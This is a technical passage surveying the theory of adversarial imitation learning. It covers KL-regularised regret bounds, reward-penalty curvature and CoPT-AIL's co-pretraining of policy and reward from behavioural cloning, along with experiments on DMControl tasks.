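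$$K\cdot\mathrm{Gap}\le\underbrace{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\mathcal L(\pi_k,r)-\mathcal L(\pi_k,r_k)\big]}_{\text{reward-learning error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J^{*}_{u_k}-J_{u_k}(\pi_k)\big]}_{\text{policy-planning error}}.$$

The reward-learning error is the reward player's regret. The remainder is exactly the learner's hindsight regret, which is its regularised shortfall from the best single policy over all rounds. The proof bounds this regret by the larger sum on the right, which allows a different best policy in each round. The learner can meet this stricter standard because it receives $r_k$ before choosing $\pi_k$, as in BRIG and OPT-AIL.

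The expert doesn't appear in the policy-planning error. The reason for using the optimum as the comparator is an identity that holds for any bounded reward $r$. If $\pi^*_r$ is the optimal policy for the regularised objective, then

$$J^{*}_{r}-J_{r}(\pi)=\tau\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi^{*}_{r,h}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

Write the right-hand side as $\tau D_r(\pi)$. Applying the identity to both the expert and the learner shows what the comparison with the expert would have been:

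$$J_{u_k}(\pi^E)-J_{u_k}(\pi_k)=\tau D_{u_k}(\pi_k)-\tau D_{u_k}(\pi^E).$$

The left side is one round's contribution to a regularised version of policy error. The proof bounds the first term on the right and drops the second. In the example with $\alpha=\tau=1$, the first term is zero at the saddle point and the second is 0.033, so regularised policy error is −0.033, while the average policy-planning error is zero.

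### Logarithmic regret under one fixed reward

The bound on the policy-planning error builds on *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which studies a learner with one fixed reward and the same KL penalty. Its motivation is the fine-tuning of language models from human feedback, which almost always uses this penalty. KL-regularised regret is the sum of $J^*_r-J_r(\pi_k)$ over the rounds.

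The optimal policy has an explicit form, called a Gibbs policy:

$$\pi^{*}_{r,h}(a\mid s)\propto\pi^{\rm ref}_h(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^{*}_{r,h}(s,a)/\tau},$$

where $Q^*_r$ now includes the future KL costs. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, KL-LSVI-UCB, fits a Q-function to past data by least squares, adds an exploration bonus to obtain an optimistic estimate $\hat Q$, and plays the Gibbs policy for $\hat Q$.

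Earlier proofs, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, bounded each round's shortfall by twice the bonuses along the learner's path. These bonuses add up to about $\sqrt K$, as in OAL. Zhao and colleagues keep the KL terms that those proofs discard and show that the shortfall is at most proportional to the squared error of $\hat Q$. After $n$ visits, a squared bonus is proportional to $1/n$, so the squared bonuses add up to only about $\log K$.

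A small example shows the effect of squaring. Action $b$ is worth 0.5 and action $a$ is worth 0.41, but the learner estimates $a$ at 0.51. A greedy learner picks $a$ and loses 0.09. With $\tau=1$ and a uniform reference, the Gibbs policy for the wrong estimates plays $a$ with probability 0.502 instead of the optimal 0.478, and the regularised shortfall is 0.00125. Halving both the estimation error and the true difference would halve the greedy learner's loss and cut the regularised learner's shortfall to a quarter.

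For Q-values between 0 and 1, the regret bound is of order $H^2d_{\mathcal F}\log\mathcal N/\tau$, where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the function classes and $d_{\mathcal F}$ is a generalized eluder dimension, which measures their complexity. For linear functions, $d_{\mathcal F}$ grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) also uses the KL identity to reduce regret to squared bonuses, but with a fixed reward.

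### Squared bonuses when the reward changes

In round $k$, Dually Regularized AIL repeats the steps of KL-LSVI-UCB with the shaped reward $u_k$. It relabels every stored transition with the regression target $u_{k,h}(s_h,a_h)+\hat V_{k,h+1}(s_{h+1})$ and plays the Gibbs policy for the resulting $\hat Q_k$. Three facts about a round are enough to bound its policy-planning error.

First, the regression is accurate up to the bonus $b_k$. The algorithm knows $u_k$ exactly, so the only noise in a target comes from the random next state. The proof bounds this noise for every pair of functions in the Q-function class $\mathcal F$ and every next-state value the algorithm could produce, then substitutes the functions from round $k$. This order matters because the current reward depends on the same transitions that the regression uses. Bounding the noise this way also keeps the covering number of the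 reward class out of the confidence bound, unlike in OPT-AIL's proof.

The reward class still matters because Bellman completeness requires $\mathcal F$ to contain $u_r$ plus the expected next value for every reward $r$ in the class. For example, if rewards are linear in $d$ features, $u_r$ contains the square of a linear function, and a linear $\mathcal F$ may need up to $d(d+1)/2$ additional features to represent it. A regression that predicted only the next state's value and added the known reward afterwards would avoid this problem.

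Second, optimism holds under each round's reward. Backward induction shows that $\hat Q_k$ is at least $Q^*_{u_k}$ everywhere. The gap at any step is at most twice the learner's expected total bonus from that step on.

Thirdly, the KL identity applies with $r=u_k$. Let $\Delta=\hat Q_k-Q^*_{u_k}$ in some state, with actions drawn from $\pi_k$. The formulas for the two Gibbs policies give

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi^*_{u_k})=\mathbb{E}[\Delta]+\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\Delta/\tau}\big]\le\frac{1}{2\tau}\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

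Since $\Delta\ge0$, the inequality follows from $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ and $\log y\le y-1$, and the terms linear in $\Delta$ cancel. Zhao and colleagues obtain a bound twice as large by gradually moving from the true values to the optimistic ones and studying how the shortfall changes.

Together, these bound the policy-planning error by $2H^2/\tau$ times the sum, over all $K$ rounds, of the squared bonuses that the learner expects to meet along its path. This sum does not depend on the order or size of the changes in the reward. Each round contributes only its own bonuses, which measure how well the past data determine a function in $\mathcal F$ at a new state and action. The eluder dimension of $\mathcal F therefore limits the total just as it does with a fixed reward. According to *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, this part of the algorithm needs the same order of episodes as KL-LSVI-UCB,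 about $H^5d_{\mathcal F}\log\mathcal N/(\tau\varepsilon)$.

### How the reward penalty absorbs noise

The quadratic penalty gives the reward player's loss curvature, which allows larger steps at the start and smaller ones later. After each episode, the algorithm computes the gradient $\hat g_k$ of the estimated loss at $r_k$ and sets

$$r_{k+1}\in\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\langle\hat g_k,r\rangle+\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|r_h-r_{k,h}\|_{k,h}^2\Big\},$$

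$$\|f\|_{k,h}^2=\frac{k\omega}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(s^i_h,a^i_h)^2+(1-\omega)\sum_{j=1}^{k}f(s_{j,h},a_{j,h})^2.$$

The first sum is over the demonstrations and the second is over the learner's own episodes. The penalty for changing the reward where there is a lot of data grows with $k$. On the demonstrations, the changes shrink like $1/k$, and their contributions to regret add up to about $\log K$. On the learner's data, the proof uses the eluder dimension of the reward class, which limits how often the reward can change sharply at the newest state and action while changing little across all earlier ones.

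Estimation noise is harder to handle, because the algorithm reuses the same $N$ demonstrations in every round and $r_k$ may have adapted to their random errors. To see how curvature helps, consider another reward $r$ whose root-mean-square difference from $r_k$ on the expert's data is $x$. Estimating the difference between their losses from the demonstrations gives an error of about $x\sqrt{L/N}$, which is small when the rewards are close. Here $L$ is the logarithm of the reward class's covering number.

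The loss of $r$ also lies above the tangent at $r_k$ by an amount proportional to $x^2$. The proof uses half of this curvature to control the updates and the other half to offset the noise:

$$x\sqrt{\frac LN}-\frac{\alpha\omega}{4}x^2\le\frac{L}{\alpha\omega N}.$$

With $L=1$, $\alpha=1$, $\omega=1/2$ and 100 demonstrations, the noise could be as large as 0.2, since two rewards differ by at most 2. After subtracting the curvature, at most 0.02 remains. With 10,000 demonstrations, these bounds fall to 0.02 and 0.0002. Without the penalty, there is no curvature to subtract, and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

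The full proof makes this precise using Freedman's inequality and, like the OPT-AIL proof, a cover of the reward class. For the demonstrations, it bounds the error for all pairs of rewards in the cover, then substitutes $r_k$ for one reward in the pair. If $\omega$ is close to 0 or 1, one of the two data sources gets almost no curvature and its error bound becomes very large.

### The bound and the ordinary imitation gap

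Dividing the total error by $K$ gives, for fixed $\omega$ and $\alpha$ at most 1,

$$\mathrm{Gap}\lesssim\frac{H}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{d_{\mathcal R}+\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{K}+\frac{\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{N}\Big)+\frac{H^5d_{\mathcal F}\log\mathcal N}{\tau K}$$

with high probability, leaving out other logarithms. Here $d_{\mathcal R}$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class, which must be convex, and $\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}$ is its covering number. If the penalties stay fixed and the function classes are not too complex, the gap shrinks like $1/K+1/N$.

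This is consistent with the $1/\varepsilon^2$ lower bounds for imitation with stochastic experts, because those bounds apply to the unregularised imitation gap. Near its minimum, the regularised objective measures squared distances. In the two-action example without the policy penalty, a learner whose probability of playing $a$ is off by $\delta$ has a saddle-point gap of about $\delta^2/(2\alpha\cdot0.1875)$. With 10,000 demonstrations, the observed frequency of $a$ is typically off by 0.0043. A learner that copies this frequency has a saddle-point gap of about 0.00005 for $\alpha=1$, but its imitation gap under the reward $(1,0)$ can still be 0.0043. A saddle-point gap of order $1/N$ therefore corresponds to an imitation gap of order $1/\sqrt N$.

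A general conversion also has to account for the bias from the penalties. Suppose the saddle-point gap is at most $\varepsilon'$. Since $\mathcal L(\pi^E,\bar r)\le0$, the smallest value of $\mathcal L(\pi,\bar r)$ is at most zero, and so $\mathcal L(\bar\pi,r^{\rm true})\le\varepsilon'$ if the reward class contains the true reward. Writing out $\mathcal L$ gives

$$V^E_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\bar\pi}_{r^{\rm true}}\le\varepsilon'+\tau\,C(\pi^E)+\frac{\alpha H}{2}.$$

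To guarantee an imitation gap of $\varepsilon$ with this inequality, all three terms must be of order $\varepsilon$. That means choosing $\alpha$ in proportion to $\varepsilon/H$ and $\tau$ in proportion to $\varepsilon/C(\pi^E)$. The theorem then requires

$$N\approx\frac{H^2\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad K\approx\frac{H^2(d_{\mathcal R}+\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R})+H^5\,C(\pi^E)\,d_{\mathcal F}\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

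The number of demonstrations is of the same order as for OPT-AIL, and the number of episodes is back to $1/\varepsilon^2$. With a uniform reference, $C(\pi^E)$ can be as large as $H\log A$, but it is much smaller with a reference close to the expert. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* also cautions that its rates don't directly apply to unregularised imitation, but it doesn't work out this conversion. It has no experiments to show whether the faster rate helps in practice.

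In bandits, which have one state and one step, no algorithm keeps the faster rate when regularisation is weak. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that with $A$ actions and $K$ rounds, KL-regularised regret is at most about $A\log^2K/\tau$ while $\tau$ is above $\sqrt{A/K}$. Below that threshold, it grows like $\sqrt{AK}$, as in an ordinary bandit. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds for both cases. With 10 actions and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is $\tau=0.01$.

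Ji and colleagues also warn that logarithmic regularised regret may not imply optimal ordinary regret. For the actions worth 0.5 and 0.41, with $\tau=1$ and a uniform reference, the regularised optimum plays the worse action 47.8% of the time. A learner that adopts this policy immediately has no regularised regret but loses 0.043 of ordinary reward in every round, so its ordinary regret grows in proportion to $K$.

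### Fast rates without a reward penalty

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a $1/N$ rate using only entropy regularisation of the policy. They assume that the algorithm knows the environment and can compute the regularised optimal policy for any reward, so their result concerns demonstrations and not exploration. Rewards are linear in $d$ features, $r_\theta=\langle\theta,\phi\rangle$, and the algorithm chooses the weights that minimise

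$$J^*_{r_\theta}-\big\langle r_\theta,\hat d^E\big\rangle,$$

the best regularised value minus the value of the demonstrations.

The curvature here comes from $J^*_{r_\theta}$. With entropy regularisation, the optimal policy changes smoothly with the weights, which makes $J^*_{r_\theta}$ a smooth convex function, curved in every direction that affects the optimal policy's behaviour. A small error in the expert's estimated features then shifts the minimum slightly, and the excess loss is proportional to the square of the error. In Dually Regularized AIL, the learner plays one approximate policy per round, and the loss for that policy would otherwise be linear in the reward, so the method adds curvature to the reward player's loss directly.

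Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure success by the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories. Once $N$ is large enough, the gap between this divergence and the smallest value possible within the reward class shrinks like $1/N$. If the expert is the regularised optimum for some reward in the class, that smallest value is zero and the learner converges to the expert. With Dually Regularized AIL, by contrast, the policy at the saddle point can differ from the expert's even in this case, because the reward penalty weakens the incentive to match the expert. In the two-action example, the expert's policy is the regularised optimum for a reward that favours $a$ by $\tau\ln3$, yet the learner ends up choosing $a$ only 63% of the time.

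They also prove that, in deterministic environments, no estimator can make the squared error in the weights, measured using the curvature, shrink faster than $d/N$ for a fixed regularisation strength. In stochastic environments, their upper bound may be larger than this. An alternative based on maximum likelihood might close this gap, but its objective is not convex, and nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can minimise it.

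The ordinary imitation gap again shrinks more slowly. If the reward class contains the true reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the gap by a statistical error of order $1/\sqrt N$ plus a bias term, which is the regularisation strength times the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies. Reducing the regularisation strength in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the bias at the same order as the statistical error, and setting the strength to zero removes the bias.

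## CoPT-AIL: why a good starting policy is not enough

The algorithms so far start from an arbitrary policy and an arbitrary reward. An obvious shortcut is to clone the expert's actions from the demonstrations first and let adversarial imitation improve the result. In practice, the cloned policy often gets worse as soon as adversarial training starts. Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, compared GAIL with and without this head start on simulated robots, with three random seeds. The table shows the final total reward per episode:

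| Task | Cloning only | GAIL from scratch | Cloning, then GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2967 | 2733 | 1238 | 4067 |
| HalfCheetah | −389 | 4547 | 3808 | 4501 |
| Hopper | 1776 | 3036 | 14 | 3593 |
| Reacher | −86.7 | −9.8 | −9.8 | −3.9 |
| Walker2d | 789 | 6718 | 712 | 6513 |

On Hopper, the pretrained learner did no better than a random policy, which earns about 15. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on 10 control tasks. Cloned policies usually got worse quickly at the start, and pretraining helped very little in most environments. Orsini and colleagues attribute this to two randomly initialised networks: the discriminator, which supplies the reward, and the critic, which estimates Q-values.

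*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (ICML 2026) gives a theoretical explanation, based on the first reward, of why a good starting policy is not enough. Its algorithm, CoPT-AIL, obtains a starting policy and a starting reward from the same cloning step.

### The reward answers the newest policy

The analysis first considers a learner that pretrains only its policy. It starts with a cloned policy $\pi_1$ and a random reward $r_1$, and each round has three steps:

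1. Compute the exact Q-function $Q_k$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ under $r_k$.
2. Update the policy by mirror descent, as in OAL: $\pi_{k+1,h}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_{k,h}(s,a)}$.
3. Choose as $r_{k+1}$ the reward in the class that most favours the demonstrations over $\pi_{k+1}$.

Because the class contains every reward between 0 and 1, step 3 sets the new reward to 1 wherever the expert's estimated occupancy exceeds the learner's, and to 0 elsewhere. At the end, the algorithm returns one of the $K$ policies at random.

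In MWAL, the learner best-responds and the reward player takes small steps. Here the roles are reversed. From round 2 on, $r_k$ is a best response to $\pi_k$, so no other reward in the class, including the true one, shows a larger gap between the demonstrations and $\pi_k$. With perfect knowledge of the expert, each of these rounds would contribute at most zero to reward error. With $N$ demonstrations, a sampling error of at most

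$$2\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|V^E_r-\hat V^E_r\big|\le2H\sqrt{\frac{2SA\log(H/\delta)}{N}}$$

remains, where $\hat V^E_r$ is the average total reward of the demonstrations. The first reward is the only exception, because the algorithm picks it without looking at any policy.

In an earlier example, a reward player that reacted only to the latest policy caused endless cycling, but the learner there also jumped to a best response each time. A learner that takes small steps can't jump back and forth like that.

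### Policy error with the expert as comparator

For policy error, the proof uses the performance difference lemma with states from the expert's episodes and the learner's Q-function:

$$V^E_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{s\sim d^E_h}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi^E_h(a\mid s)-\pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)\big)Q_{k,h}(s,a)\Big].$$

Fix one state and step, and leave them out of the notation. Taking the logarithm of the policy update and averaging over the expert's actions gives

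$$\sum_a(\pi^E-\pi_k)(a)\,Q_k(a)=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E\|\pi_k)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E\|\pi_{k+1})}{\eta}+\frac1\eta\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_k}\big[e^{\eta(Q_k(a)-\bar Q_k)}\big],$$

where $\bar Q_k$ is the average of $Q_k$ under $\pi_k$. The last term is at most $\eta H^2/2$, because the Q-values lie between 0 and $H$. When the proof adds up the rounds, the KL terms cancel in pairs and only the first one matters:

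$$\text{policy error}\le\frac{1}{\eta K}\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^E_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{1,h}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\,\Big|\,\pi^E\Big]+\frac{\eta H^3}{2}.$$

As in OAL's analysis, this only works for a fixed comparator. The expert is fixed, and cloning is useful because the expert is the comparator. A bound on hindsight regret would instead contain the divergence from the best policy in hindsight, which may be far from a clone of the expert.

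A uniform starting policy has a total divergence of at most $H\log A$. Cloning reduces this to about $SAH/N$, according to a bound by Tiapkin and colleagues. With the best step size for each, the bound on policy error drops from order $H^2\sqrt{\log A/K}$ to $H^2\sqrt{SA/(KN)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Cloning therefore improves the bound once $N$ exceeds roughly $SA/\log A$. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is about 290 demonstrations, before accounting for the omitted constants and logarithmic factors.

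### How much the first reward can cost

Together, these steps give Proposition 1. With a cloned starting policy, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$V^E_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\hat\pi}_{r^{\rm true}}\lesssim\frac1K\Big[\big(V^E_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\pi_1}_{r^{\rm true}}\big)-\big(V^E_{r_1}-V^{\pi_1}_{r_1}\big)\Big]+H\sqrt{\frac{SA}{N}}+H^2\sqrt{\frac{SA}{KN}}.$$

The first term is the error of the first reward. The paper calls it the dominant bottleneck because a random $r_1$ may be very far from the true reward.

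However, the term also depends on how far the clone is from the expert. The bracket equals $\langle r^{\rm true}-r_1,\,d^E-d^{\pi_1}\rangle$, which is small for every bounded $r_1$ if the two occupancies nearly match. It is at most $2H$ times the total variation distance between the expert's and the clone's trajectories. Pinsker's inequality and the cloning bound limit it to about $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SA/N}$. Divided by $K$, this is smaller than the bound on policy error by a factor of $\sqrt{HK}$. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't show that the first reward is the bottleneck when rewards are between 0 and 1, as the proof assumes.

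An example with two actions and one step shows how quickly this idealised learner recovers from a bad reward. The expert plays $a$ with probability 0.731, the clone plays it with probability 0.68, and the true reward is $(1,0)$. The first reward happens to be $(0,1)$, the reverse of the true reward. With $\eta=0.1$, the first update lowers the learner's probability of $a$ to 0.658. The next reward favours $a$, because the learner plays it less often than the expert does, and the probability is back at 0.68 after two rounds.

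Practical algorithms adjust a reward network gradually instead of solving for the best reward, so a bad start can last much longer. If the reward in the example stayed at $(0,1)$ for 20 rounds, the probability of $a$ would fall to 0.22.

Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *OLLIE*. They ran the pretrained policies for more than 100 episodes and trained the discriminator on that data before fine-tuning began, which remedied the early drop. Their method avoids running those episodes by deriving a matching discriminator from offline data. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) similarly pretrains both a model that handles images and text and its discriminator, because a discriminator that separates the two kinds of output too easily provides no useful signal.

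Other evidence suggests that the reward is only part of the problem. Jena and colleagues had also trained their discriminator to tell the expert from the cloned policy, and performance still collapsed on Hopper. They suspect that warm-started networks generalise less well. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) describes an early drop in performance in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. Its remedies are more frequent critic updates and a term that keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour. Proposition 1 can't account for a bad critic, because it assumes exact Q-values.

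### Shaping changes the reward but not the comparison

It is generally impossible to recover the true reward from demonstrations, which seems to be an obstacle to pretraining a reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider a soft-optimal expert, whose policy is optimal for the reward plus an entropy bonus. Even if we know the environment and the expert's policy completely, one number per state in the reward remains undetermined. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a reward consists of $SA$ numbers, but a policy fixes only $S(A-1)$ of them because its probabilities add up to 1 in each state. Demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

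CoPT-AIL doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity. Take any function $\Phi_h(s)$ of the state and step, called a potential, with $\Phi_{H+1}=0$, and define the shaped reward

$$\tilde r_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[\Phi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\,\big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a\big]-\Phi_h(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this kind of shaping in 1999. Arbitrary bonuses can change which behaviour is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A potential prevents this because leaving a state takes away whatever bonus the agent gained by entering it.

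To see why, add up the shaped rewards over an episode. Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}=V^{\pi}_r-\Phi_1(s_1)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

Subtracting the values of two policies cancels $\Phi_1(s_1)$, so $V^{\pi'}_{\tilde r}-V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}=V^{\pi'}_r-V^{\pi}_r$. Policy error is an average of such differences, so shaping leaves it unchanged, even with a different potential in every round. Regret is also unchanged, because shaping preserves both the optimal policy and the difference between its value and the learner's. Reward error, hindsight regret and the per-round optimality gap are unchanged too.

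Shaping doesn't affect the learner's updates if the Q-values are exact. It shifts all Q-values in a state by the same amount, $-\Phi_h(s)$, and the mirror-descent update cancels this shift when it rescales the probabilities. But shaping can move rewards outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case any proof constants that depend on that range need checking.

### One cloning step for both policy and reward

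A soft-optimal expert with an entropy bonus of strength 1 follows the Gibbs policy

$$\pi^E_h(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q^{\rm soft}_h(s,a)-V^{\rm soft}_h(s)\big),$$

where the soft values include future entropy bonuses. Taking logarithms and writing $Q^{\rm soft}$ as the immediate reward plus the expected next value gives

$$\log\pi^E_h(a\mid s)=r^{\rm true}_h(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[V^{\rm soft}_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\,\big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a\big]-V^{\rm soft}_h(s).$$

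The right-hand side is the true reward shaped with the potential $V^{\rm soft}$. An algorithm can therefore use the expert's log-probabilities as a reward without knowing the potential or the transitions. In the two-action example, the expert is soft-optimal for the reward $(1,0)$. Its action probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and their logarithms are −0.313 and −1.313, which are the true rewards minus 1.313.

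CoPT-AIL clones the expert once and uses the clone to set both the initial policy, $\pi_1=\pi^{\rm BC}$, and the initial reward, $r_{1,h}(s,a)=\log\pi^{\rm BC}_h(a\mid s)$. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. The clone's mistakes can accumulate over an episode and lead it into unfamiliar states. Its log-probabilities are less vulnerable to this problem when used as a reward, because the algorithm evaluates them one action at a time, but they are still unreliable in states the demonstrations don't cover.

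*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) had already derived a reward from a cloned policy in this way, using the logarithm of the ratio of the cloned policy to a prior policy. Its basic algorithm keeps that reward fixed, whereas CoPT-AIL updates it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a closely related equivalence, that entropy-regularised adversarial imitation and cloning by maximum likelihood have the same solutions when the reward class consists of the log-probabilities of a class of policies, scaled by the strength of the entropy bonus. Under such a reward, the corresponding policy is soft-optimal and every soft value is zero, so the adversarial loss reduces to the cloning loss. This holds even for a finite set of demonstrations, so interacting with the environment adds nothing when the rewards come from this class. CoPT-AIL can improve on cloning because its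 later rewards come from a different class and depend on the states the learner visits.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Since shaping leaves value differences unchanged, the proof can replace the true reward with $\log\pi^E$. The first reward's error, before division by $K$, is then exactly

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_h\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E_h\|\pi^{\rm BC}_h)\,\Big|\,\pi^E\Big]+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_h\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\rm BC}_h\|\pi^E_h)\,\Big|\,\pi^{\rm BC}\Big].$$

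For small errors, both divergences are proportional to the square of the clone's error, while the error with a random reward is proportional to the clone's error. In the example, the error is 0.102 with the wrong reward $(0,1)$ and 0.013 with the clone's log-probabilities.

The second divergence is an average over states that the clone visits, while the demonstrations come from states that the expert visits. Theorem 1 accounts for the difference with the coefficient $C=\max_{s,h}d^{\rm BC}_h(s)/d^E_h(s)$, where $d_h(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$. With high probability, the imitation gap is then at most of order

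$$\frac{CSAH^2}{KN}+H\sqrt{\frac{SA}{N}}+H^2\sqrt{\frac{SA}{KN}}.$$

The coefficient $C$ can be large. Suppose the expert takes one of two actions with probability 0.001, and that action doesn't occur in 10 demonstrations. The theorem's version of cloning adds one to every action count to avoid zero probabilities, so the clone takes this action with probability 1/12, about 83 times the expert's probability. If the action is the only way into some state, $C$ is at least 83.

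The table gives upper bounds for each kind of start, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The first entry in the second row comes from the calculation above that uses Pinsker's inequality.

| Starting point | First reward's error | Policy error | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy, random reward | $H/K$ | $H^2\sqrt{\log A/K}$ | $H\sqrt{SA/N}$ |
| Cloned policy, random reward | $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SA/N}/K$ | $H^2\sqrt{SA/(KN)}$ | $H\sqrt{SA/N}$ |
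| Cloned policy and reward | $CSAH^2/(KN)$ | $H^2\sqrt{SA/(KN)}$ | $H\sqrt{SA/N}$ |

Pretraining the reward can reduce the entry in the first column, but the entries in the other two columns already determine the order of the bound in the second row. The theorem therefore doesn't prove a better overall rate than cloning the policy alone.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares its bound with OAL's instead, and finds an improvement when $N$ is at least about $C\sqrt{SAH^2/K}$. (The main text has $K^2$ under the root, but the appendix has $K$, which is what the algebra gives.) Part of the improvement comes from a sharper concentration inequality, which reduces the sampling error by a factor of $\sqrt H$ and works equally well for OAL. If both bounds use it, an improvement also requires $N$ to exceed roughly the smaller of $H^2$ and $SA/\log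 A$. The remaining advantage comes from the cloned policy and the best-responding reward player.

The strongest idealisation is the assumption of exact Q-values. Computing them requires the transition probabilities, as does computing the learner's exact occupancy for the reward update. $K$ therefore counts updates rather than episodes, and the theorem does not bound how much interaction with the environment the learner needs. The comparison also assumes exact Q-values for OAL, which removes the effect of exploration from OAL's bound. Finally, the analysis covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

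The expert must be soft-optimal with an entropy bonus of known strength. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that shaping the reward preserves the soft-optimal policy, but rescaling it makes the policy more or less random. If the strength were 0.1, using the log-probabilities as a shaped reward would make that reward ten times too large.

The proof also has a smaller gap that is easy to repair. It assumes Q-values between 0 and $H$, but log-probabilities are negative. Adding one to the counts keeps the log-probabilities above $-\log(N+A)$, so the first round's contribution to the step-size term grows by at most a factor of $\log^2(N+A)$. The other rounds are unaffected.

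### Experiments on eight control tasks

The experiments used eight DMControl tasks: Walker Stand, Walker Walk, Walker Run, Hopper Stand, Hopper Hop, Cartpole Swingup, Finger Spin and Cheetah Run. The learner had 20 demonstrations on Walker Run, Finger Spin and Cheetah Run, and 10 on the others. The baselines were behavioural cloning, IQLearn, PPIL, FILTER, HyPE and OLLIE, and each method ran with three random seeds.

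CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as every baseline on all eight tasks. On Cartpole Swingup, Finger Spin and both Hopper tasks, it came close to the expert with far fewer interactions. It was also competitive with the baselines at 5, 10, 15 and 20 demonstrations. These comparisons have some weaknesses, because CoPT-AIL's policy and reward networks had 1,024 units per layer, compared with 256 for the interactive baselines. OLLIE also lacked the second dataset of imperfect behaviour that it normally uses.

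In an ablation, pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining, and unstable on Cartpole Swingup and Finger Spin. Pretraining the reward as well made learning faster and steadier, especially on Walker Stand and Walker Walk. The pretrained reward still separated expert data from the learner's data when adversarial training began, so the reward network kept what it had gained from cloning.

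The practical version differs greatly from the procedure in the theorem. It learns Q-values with a neural network and takes a single gradient step on the reward in each round, so a bad first reward can persist. Its experts are trained with DrQ-v2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use the entropy bonus the theorem assumes.

A further test measured the first reward's error on six tasks, using the benchmark's own reward as the true one and 20 trajectories to estimate each value. The table shows the error divided by the episode length:

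| Task | Random reward | Pretrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 56.76 | 1.51 |
| Walker Run | 52.44 | 1.49 |
| Hopper Hop | 35.21 | 0.63 |
| Hopper Stand | 7.30 | 1.84 |
| Finger Spin | 27.66 | 1.93 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 2.69 | −10.77 |

On five of the six tasks, pretraining reduced the error by a factor of 4 to 56. The benchmark's rewards are at most 1 per step, so errors as large as 56.76 must come almost entirely from the scale of the random network's outputs. Rewards this large are well outside the range Proposition 1 assumes and can do much more damage than its bound allows.

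Cartpole Swingup doesn't fit the theory. The measured error of the pretrained reward was negative, but under the theorem's assumptions this error is a sum of KL divergences and can't be negative, apart from sampling noise. Its size also increased, from 2.69 to 10.77. CoPT-AIL still had one of its clearest advantages on this task, so a more accurate first reward probably doesn't explain its success there.

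## Comparing with the expert or with the best policy under each reward

CoPT-AIL's proof compares the learner with the expert, while OPT-AIL's compares it with the best policy for each inferred reward. A learner that only has to do as well as the expert can concentrate its exploration on states the expert visits, while one that looks for the best policy may have to explore the whole environment.

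### A tree that takes exponentially long to search

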